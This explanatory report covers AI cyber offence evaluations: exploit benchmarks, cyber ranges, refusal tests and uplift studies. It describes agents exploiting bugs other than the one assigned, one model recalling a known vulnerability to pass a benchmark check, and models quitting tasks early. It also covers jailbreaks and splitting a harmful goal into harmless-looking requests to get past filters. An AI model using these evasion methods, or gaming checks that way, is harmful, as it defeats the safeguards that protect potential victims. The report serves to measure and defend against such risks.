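# Measuring autonomous exploitation by AI agents, and the problem of attacks split into harmless-looking steps

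## What cyber offence evaluations measure and the terms they use

Cyber offence evaluations test how well an AI system can break into computers. AI developers run them on their own models before release, and university groups, security firms and governments run them too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Early language models could do little more than answer questions about hacking. Current ones can run commands, read the output and try again, so evaluators now measure what a model can break into without human help.

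Developers use evaluation results to decide how much protection a model needs. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

### From a crash to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a real security breach, such as running unauthorised code. For example, suppose a program that opens files from strangers crashes on a malformed file. The crash may be only a nuisance, or it may be a sign of a vulnerability. If it is a sign of one, a skilled attacker could prepare a different file that makes the program follow the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. That file would be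 an exploit, and it would give the attacker access to any protected data the program has permission to read.

Most of the difficulty lies in getting from a crash to control. Some flaws allow only a crash, and modern systems have defences designed to stop an attacker at this point. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this step. An AI system receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to produce a working exploit.

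Evaluators need to distinguish a real breach from a plausible but false claim of one. They usually do this with a flag, a secret value placed in the test system where the AI has no legitimate way to read it. If the AI submits the correct value, the evaluators know it broke in. In ExploitGym, the test environment generates each flag dynamically, so a model cannot have memorised it.

Security professionals also classify vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A one-day is already public, while a zero-day is still unknown to the software's maintainers, so they have had no days to fix it. A test that supplies a one-day measures only exploitation, because someone else has already found the vulnerability, while a test that requires a zero-day also measures discovery.

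Cyber offence evaluations nearly always test an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next step. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. When AISI improved the scaffold around one leading model without changing the model itself, the success rate on a set of AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

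### Capability, refusal and deployed risk

A claim about how dangerous a model is at hacking may rest on any of three quite different measurements, and people often mix them up. Capability is what the model can do when nothing holds it back. Refusal is what it declines to do. Deployed risk is what an attacker can achieve with the product as the company sells it, with every safeguard running. (Safeguards here means measures against misuse: refusals that the developer has trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, account checks and monitoring.)

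To measure capability, evaluators switch off safeguards as far as they can, because an attempt stopped by a filter would otherwise look like a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through special access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic remove the filters for approved security research. AISI did much the same for its hardest simulated network, and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Capability can't be fully separated from safeguards, since removing a filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place. In Wang and colleagues' tests, across 898 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused on safety grounds 36 times and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. Each refusal counts as a failure, so the capability figures for these models are probably a little low.

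In a refusal test, the evaluator sends the model requests it ought to decline and counts how often it does. The requests usually include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This may well be a large improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests target the model without the production safeguards and so measure only one layer of protection. It also says that attacker models wrote one fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes those earlier models look worse. If the same is true of the set behind the 91.5%, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Refusal rates also don't measure skill, since a model that refuses nearly everything could still be very good at hacking.

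Deployed risk is the hardest of the three to measure. Wang and colleagues offer a small comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without safeguards. With safeguards off, it produced working exploits for 120 of the 898 targets. OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used a tool and the rest while it was still exploring.

Neither number measures the risk to the public. The 120 is for a product that ordinary customers cannot buy. The zero is for a test in which the agent got the benchmark's standard instructions and nobody tried to get round the filters, although real attackers do try. By the end of 2025, AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of malicious requests for every system it had tested, but finding them was taking more work. Of two models released six months apart, one took an expert ten minutes to jailbreak for requests about biological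 misuse, and the other took more than seven hours.

OpenAI also gives different customers different levels of access to Astra. It planned to open the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more defenders. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a model that refuses more. The company's published benchmark results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, which it notes is not the default configuration. Anyone thoroughly assessing deployed risk would have to specify which customer they mean.

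### Test formats

The simplest format is the question set, a list of security questions that are marked automatically. It takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, but it measures only knowledge, and a model may know how an attack works without being able to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag puzzles require the agent to act. They come from competitions and training courses for people, and each is a small self-contained system with a stated goal and a flag to retrieve. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with penetration testing, the professional work of attacking a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. A penetration tester has no flag to look for and has to choose what to attack, judge when the evidence amounts to a finding, and stay inside the part of the network that the client has authorised. A puzzle removes nearly all of those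 decisions, which makes it easy to score but also means that a high score may not carry over to penetration testing.

Exploitation benchmarks, ExploitGym among them, use flaws from real software in place of invented puzzles, and typically tell the agent where the flaw is.

In a cyber range, an agent must attack a simulated network in many steps, from first access to a final goal. End-to-end success means completing the whole attack without human help. Ranges test whether an agent can sustain a plan over a long task, but they have tended to be easy targets. AISI has described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls.

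Other assessments use real software with no planted flaws. OpenAI had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown vulnerabilities and turned them into working exploits. A working exploit is strong evidence of capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because nobody knows beforehand whether the software contains a usable flaw.

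The same model can seem much more or less capable depending on the format of the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, well-scoped tasks at least once and averaged 59% on full attack scenarios. On challenges with real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and none in the top class, "Elite". The drop partly reflects the scoring, because solving a task at least once is a more generous standard than an average.

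Studies with human participants measure misuse uplift, which is how much more often an attacker succeeds with a given model than with the other help available. They come closest to measuring deployed risk, because they test a person using a product. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI at the research organisation RAND. They gave 157 people, from novices to the technically trained, a set of attack exercises, and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest exercise, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Half of those with AI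 met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups, so the safeguards at least slowed them down.

The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the trial tested people using chatbots and ended in January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, on instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Human studies are slow, and by the time this one was published in May, an agent could solve the challenges itself.

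A person and an agent together may also get further than either does separately. Yu and colleagues gave 40 penetration testers, in 20 matched pairs, eight hours each on identical copies of a test network. Of those with an AI agent, 65% made a finding on the internal systems, against 15% of those without. The agent working alone never reached those systems, but it scored 76 points, more than the average for either group of people (about 66 with AI and 27 without), because it found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network. An agent can therefore score well and still fail at the part of the task that an attacker would care about most. The agent's solo result comes from one run of one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and a stronger model might have got in unaided.

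### Dual use

Penetration testers break into systems to help defend them. An organisation with hundreds of known flaws cannot fix them all at once, and working exploits show which ones are serious. Wang and colleagues list assessing severity, prioritising patches and checking defences among the legitimate uses of the ability they measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards growing cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. This suggests that developers would struggle to build a strong programming agent without this skill.

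The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a defensive exercise in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search public government code for weaknesses. They identified 407, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. The cost excludes staff time, and the teams already knew about some of the weaknesses. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that any of the 407 had been exploited. The government also cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

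A score on an offence test measures an ability. How much harm follows depends on who has access to the model, what the safeguards stop and how quickly defenders use the same ability to repair their systems. Sperisen and colleagues similarly object that tests covering only offence leave out any help AI gives defenders. They propose putting active defenders into the test environment, though they admit this is complex and expensive. It also makes the result depend on how good the defenders are.

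### Whole tasks and divided work

The main difficulty is that most of these tests give one agent a whole task, while an attacker can divide the work among separate requests, accounts, models and people. An agent that fails the whole task may still do most of the parts well, and a model that would refuse the whole task may help with a part that looks innocent on its own. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies this directly with a benchmark of eight tasks that tests whether models assist low-skill attackers when a harmful goal is split into benign substeps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 56 targets that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 such targets, so an attacker who combined the two would have more working exploits than either model produced alone. The same researchers point out that a sophisticated attacker could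 finish by hand a partial exploit that the benchmark records as a failure. Safeguards have a similar problem, because a filter that checks a single conversation covers only one piece of the work. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and broadened the scope of its monitoring for users it considers high risk.

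## Benchmarks that start from a known vulnerability

The easiest way to test exploitation on real software is to use one-days, because evaluators can rebuild the old, unpatched version of the program and already know that the flaw exists.

### Early results and how quickly they aged

In 2024 Fang, Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 15 one-day vulnerabilities. Their paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reports that the model exploited 87% of them. Each vulnerability accounts for almost seven percentage points, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

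Two larger benchmarks followed, with 40 tasks each. Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took its tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. CVE-Bench (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) used critical flaws in real web applications, taken from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents exploited at most 13% of CVE-Bench's tasks when that benchmark came out. Models had improved since the GPT-4 study, so the drop from 87% to 13% surely comes from harder tasks and different test conditions, and a percentage from one of these benchmarks means very little to a reader who doesn't know what was in it.

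By September 2026, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles because both were saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that their scores no longer showed which models were stronger.

Saturation also made it harder to compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two were close to saturated, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to capture what the model could do.

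Much bigger benchmarks existed, but many tested only whether an agent could trigger a crash. CyberGym, for instance, covers 1,507 vulnerabilities, and an agent passes a task by crashing the vulnerable program. Lee and Brumley point out that vulnerability researchers consider this a low bar. Two benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, test the work that comes after the crash but score it quite differently.

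### ExploitGym, from input to verdict

Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym from 898 real, already patched vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in userspace programs (software that runs outside the operating system's core), such as the video tool FFmpeg. Another 185 are in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, build instructions, the compiled program, a written description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. Some vulnerabilities had no such input because people had found them by other means, such as reading the code, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked it by hand. By default, they withhold the patch, which would reveal the root cause.

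The agent attacks a copy of the program on a separate target system. It can try repeatedly within the time limit and reset the target to a clean state when an attempt goes wrong. The flag is on the target, and the agent can reach it only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have.

To succeed at a task, the agent must submit the correct flag, and a second AI agent must judge that the exploit really used the vulnerability supplied. The judge reviews the record of the whole run, the exploit and the task materials.

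One of GPT-5.4's successes shows how far the supplied input can be from a working exploit. The input crashed only a debugging build of V8 and caused a harmless error on the normal build. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying fault, gained increasing control over the program's memory, then ran code on the target and retrieved the flag. The bug was first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have remembered a published exploit. But the researchers had switched off several of V8's defences for this run, and when they switched them back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code on the target.

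### The results from May 2026

In the main runs, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the defences off. The last column of the table shows how many of its successes each agent repeated with standard defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
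| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13%. Mythos Preview had more successes on userspace programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27), but GPT-5.5 had more on the Linux kernel (22 to 12). No other model exploited more than one kernel bug. Wang and colleagues regard the kernel tasks as an especially important sign of advanced ability. Other processes constantly disturb the kernel's memory, many of its bugs depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control, and a failed attempt leaves few clues about what went wrong.

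Some of the low scores seem to reflect models giving up too early. Opus 4.7 succeeded on fewer than half as many tasks as the older Opus 4.6. The researchers read the records of its runs and found that it often stopped after deciding that the vulnerability could not be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It might have succeeded on more tasks if a user had told it to keep going.

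It's also unclear what a perfect score would be, because the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. Across all their runs, including some with a longer time limit, at least one agent succeeded on 239 of the tasks. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about two-thirds of those 239, but only 17% of all the tasks. Its success rate on the tasks that can be exploited is probably somewhere in between.

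### Which bug did the agent use?

The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, captured 226 and 210 flags. The judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's because the agent had exploited a different bug from the one supplied. Excluding these flags widens the gap between the models from 16 tasks to 37.

Usually, the agent had come across a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it gave up on the supplied vulnerability and looked for new ones elsewhere in the program.

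Wang and colleagues give good reasons for using the stricter count. Old versions of software often contain several flaws, some of them much easier to exploit than the intended one, and agents may already know about them from training. Requiring every agent to use the same bug makes the comparison fairer. Defenders also need results for a specific flaw to judge how serious it is.

An attacker, however, doesn't care which bug gets them in, so the flag count is arguably the better measure of misuse risk. The 159 rejected break-ins are also worrying, because at least some of them show agents finding vulnerabilities on their own in a test that was meant to exclude discovery.

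The stricter count also depends on how accurate the judge is. The researchers checked two judges, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.6, against human labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs in which an agent had captured the flag, and set aside one that neither could decide. On the other 58, the GPT-5.5 judge matched the human verdict every time and the Opus 4.6 judge matched it 56 times. In both mismatches, the Opus judge wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated bug.

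For most models, both judges scored every captured flag and a person settled disagreements, which arose in about 6% of 313 cases. But Anthropic helped to run the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Opus judge scored those. That judge made both of the mistakes found in the audit, where it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug. If it was wrong equally often on Mythos Preview's runs, about five of the 157 successes should not have counted. Even at three times that error rate, Mythos Preview would be ahead of GPT-5.5, so the ranking is probably sound.

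### The effect of standard defences

Most modern systems load a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. V8 also has a sandbox, which isolates the memory a web page's code can use from the rest of the process.

Wang and colleagues reran each agent on the tasks where it had succeeded, this time with such defences switched on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 on userspace programs, from 38 to 17 on V8 and from 12 to 3 on the kernel. Overall, it succeeded again on 29% of its tasks, GPT-5.5 on 18%, GPT-5.4 on 6%, and the other models on none.

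The defences stop most of the exploits, and they stop weaker models almost completely. They also increase Mythos Preview's relative lead over GPT-5.5, from 1.3 times as many successes with the defences off to more than twice as many with them on. A benchmark run with the defences off may therefore understate how far ahead the best model is on the systems people use.

The size of the fall is a little uncertain because each task got only one attempt in the main runs, and the researchers repeated only the tasks the agent had solved. Some of those first successes were probably lucky, and the agent might have failed the second time even if nothing had changed. This would make the defences look more effective than they are.

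### ExploitBench's ladder

ExploitGym gives no credit for a nearly finished exploit. Lee and Brumley object that a single pass or fail doesn't show where an agent got stuck. They describe exploitation as a ladder of abilities that an attacker gains one after another, and their benchmark records how high the agent climbs.

ExploitBench uses 41 V8 vulnerabilities, with 16 flags for each. A flag marks an ability the agent has demonstrated, unlike in ExploitGym, where it is a secret value to retrieve. The flags fall into five tiers, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each of four models, out of nine tested, earned at least one flag on in each tier.

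| Tier | What the agent has to demonstrate | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| 3 | Some control over memory inside the V8 sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | Access to memory or addresses outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
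| 1 | Control over what the program executes, up to running any code the attacker likes | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike in ExploitGym, the agent gets the patch and a short description, but no input that triggers the bug. This is arguably closer to the position of a real attacker with a one-day in open-source software, who can usually read the published fix. Having the patch also makes the bottom tier easy, because it shows the faulty lines and often includes a test that triggers a basic form of the bug.

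The standard defences stay on. Each model gets three runs at each bug, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit would penalise models whose providers were slow that day, and a cost limit would penalise more expensive models.

A program grades the agent, without an AI judge. For the lower tiers, it compares how the vulnerable and patched versions of V8 respond to the agent's input. For the higher tiers, it sets a challenge that the agent can pass only with the ability being tested, such as reading a random number from memory that should be out of reach. The program repeats the challenge three times with the memory rearranged, and the agent has to pass every time. An exploit that works only occasionally gets no credit, although a patient attacker might still find it useful.

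### Where the models got stuck

Eight of the nine models were publicly available. In the standard setup, none of these eight achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the bugs, meaning they never gained the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. A pass-or-fail test would have given all eight a score of zero, but the ladder shows how far each one got. Four, including Kimi K2.6, could often trigger a bug but rarely or never got further. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regularly gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it.

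Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, got past the sandbox on 21 bugs and went on to full code execution on 18 of them. So the sandbox seems to have been the hard part for the other models, and a model that could get past it could usually achieve full code execution.

More turns would probably not have helped the other models much. Their runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have stalled near the limit if a shortage of turns had been the cause. Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning, and they treat Mythos Preview's result as a sign of what public models would soon be able to do.

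The kind of bug also mattered, but mainly for the weaker models. They did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, where the relevant code is fairly self-contained. They did worst on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, because exploiting those requires reasoning about many interacting steps. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

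The researchers also tested how much the software around the model affected the results. In one variant, the software sent the agent reminders, such as to keep working if it stopped early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because many more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 bugs instead of 18. In another variant, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and achieved code execution on one bug, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run. These effects are small compared with the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

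Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs when the standard runs and the runs with reminders are combined. A figure of 18 is also cited, and it is lower only because it counts fewer attempts.

Mythos Preview's standard runs cost $204 each on average, or roughly $1,400 per bug on which it achieved code execution, including the cost of failed runs. Google has offered a $10,000 bounty for each of these bugs to the first researcher to produce a working exploit against the deployed version of V8. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the benchmark tests V8 outside a full browser.

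At least one result surprised an expert. Lee had privately discussed a plan of attack for one of the bugs with the developer of an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the plan, and according to Cheng and colleagues, its exploit was far more reliable than the publicly known ones. This is a single anecdote, but it is a reason to be careful with expert predictions of what a model won't be able to do.

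### What each way of scoring reveals and hides

Pass-or-fail scoring is easy to understand and works for any kind of software. ExploitGym can put a flag behind a video tool, a browser engine or a kernel and count break-ins the same way, which makes its 898 tasks feasible. ExploitBench's checks are built into V8, so building the same ladder for the Linux kernel would require new checks. Its results are also weaker evidence about software in general, because they come from 41 bugs in one program.

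Pass-or-fail scoring gives little warning, because a model that fails every task may be far from succeeding or one step short on all of them. On ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 bugs, more than GPT-5.5 did, but a count of completed exploits would not show this. Such partial progress is useful to an attacker who can complete the remaining steps by other means.

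Graded scores can also overstate an agent's ability. ExploitBench keeps a flag once the agent has earned it, even if later attempts fail to reproduce it, and the headline results combine flags from three separate runs. An agent may therefore have demonstrated several abilities without combining them in one exploit. The agent also gets a description of the checks, which amounts to a list of intermediate goals that an expert would already know but a novice attacker might not.

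Cybench uses an older form of partial credit. It splits its puzzles into subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps with known answers, and the last one asks for the flag. The agent's answers show where it failed. But the questions follow one particular solution, so they also act as hints and make the test easier than if the agent were given only the final goal. They are also little help to an agent that would have found a different way in. ExploitBench largely avoids this dependence on one solution, because its flags record what the agent can do, whatever method it used.

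The two May benchmarks also differ in what counts as the top result. ExploitGym accepts any route to unauthorised code execution that starts from the right bug. ExploitBench requires a more specific kind of code execution, chosen to match what an attacker on the web would need to achieve in a real browser. Lee and Brumley accept that ExploitGym's method is better for measuring what fraction of bugs lead to some form of code execution. They also warn against treating their own scores as the success rate of real attacks. A real attacker would still have to turn the exploit into something useful, avoid detection, and make it work on systems whose exact version is unknown.

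### The scores for GPT-6 Astra

ExploitBench soon became too easy to measure further progress by the strongest model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model it describes scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were tested without production safeguards. The paper gives a score of 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

These percentages are averages across the bugs. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each bug. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the bug scores 100%. Otherwise, the score is the share of the 16 flags that the model earned across the five attempts. Astra's perfect average therefore means that it achieved code execution at least once on each of the 41 tasks. In May, GPT-5.5 had done so on one task, and only in Codex.

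A score below 100% is much harder to interpret. A model that earned every flag in the three lowest tiers without ever escaping the sandbox would score 56%. Sol's 78.5% must include progress beyond that point, but the average alone isn't enough to tell how many bugs the model fully exploited. That count would be more useful for deciding on safeguards.

In one of the tasks behind the perfect score, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different V8 vulnerability and achieved code execution through that one. ExploitGym uses a judge to reject this kind of success. Lee and Brumley had argued that their automatic checks made such a judge unnecessary, but this case suggests that they were too confident. OpenAI believes that familiarity with old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. Astra scored 39.0% on a rebuilt version of the benchmark with newer bugs.

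The models for which OpenAI lists ExploitGym results still fail most of the tasks. According to OpenAI, Astra succeeded on 42.4% and Sol on 30.3%, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. The conditions have changed since May, when GPT-5.5 scored 13%. The benchmark now has 869 tasks, the agents work entirely offline, and OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit, though it says these models are fast enough that this makes little difference.

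Even so, the change is far too large for the new conditions to explain. Astra successfully exploited about 368 tasks, compared with 239 for all the models tested in May together. At least 129 of the tasks that none of those models exploited are therefore exploitable, and nobody yet knows how many of the remaining 500 are.

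## Tests on simulated networks and real systems

In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, an agent works on one program and has information about the flaw. Someone breaking into a company also has to find out which machines are on the network, get into one of them, look for something that gives access to the next (often a stored password), and repeat this until they reach their target. In a cyber range, an agent has to do all of this in one continuous attempt.

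AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced systems, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building its own networks, with a mix of operating systems and realistic layouts. It also planned to include defensive tools, though its first networks lacked them.

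A long attack is harder than its parts because the agent has more chances to fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the agent will finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it instead notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 92%. The steps of a real attack aren't independent, and an agent that misunderstands a problem may fail the second time for the same reason. Still, an agent that recovers well from failures can finish attacks that a slightly more skilled agent with poor recovery can't.

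The agent also has to plan, because nobody tells it which machine to attack next. It can waste hours on a machine that doesn't bring it closer to its goal, and it may need a password it found much earlier in the run.

### How evaluators build and score a range

A range is a network of virtual machines, called hosts, that evaluators set up like a company's computers. The evaluators then decide where the agent starts, what it must reach and how long it has.

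AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts in four subnets, or separate sections of the network, according to The Decoder. The agent starts with no passwords or other credentials but is already connected to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. It has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

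In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent works in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, on a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. To support such a long run, the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the record as it goes.

The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can report how far an agent gets on average as well as how often it finishes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs and finished the whole attack in three of them. The three full runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time,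 which never finished. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it completed.

Counting steps also has weaknesses, because the steps differ in difficulty and follow a route the designers planned. An agent that found a different way to the database would be hard to score fairly.

Cost is the other common measure. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a 100-million-token range run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. These are prices per attempt, whether or not the agent makes progress, so the model with the cheapest runs is not necessarily the cheapest way to complete an attack.

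### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had made three full runs of The Last Ones, the first by any model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which suggests it was better at single problems than at linking them, although the two tests differ in many other ways, including the number of tokens the agent could use.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 runs, although The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. AISI notes that a model can become noticeably more capable between checkpoints without a new release. A result for "Mythos Preview" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the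 checkpoint.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but no model had completed it before the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary office computers between the attacker and the industrial equipment. Because they never reached that equipment, AISI notes, their failure is little evidence of how well they can attack industrial systems.

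Because neither range had defenders, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to tell the strongest models apart.

AISI had only two of these ranges, so it estimated how quickly models were improving from a larger set of shorter tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. The shorter tasks had become too easy as well, so AISI needed a harder range.

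### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a way through a network in which nobody has planted one. Zero Energy's designers didn't know whether a way through existed, whereas the designers of the earlier ranges had built in a weak path.

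*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work and security software on individual machines. The agent started with a computer on the network and no login. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. To prove that it had done so, it had to retrieve the administrator's password in the scrambled form Windows stores, which served as a flag.

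AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

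GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months of construction, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares building a test with passing it. The results don't include a figure for how long human attackers would take on Zero Energy.

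How the models worked may matter more than how fast they were. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it regards the results as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models. In The Last Ones, a model could get a long way by recognising familiar kinds of weakness, but that was much less likely to be enough in a network that specialists had tried to secure.

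### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

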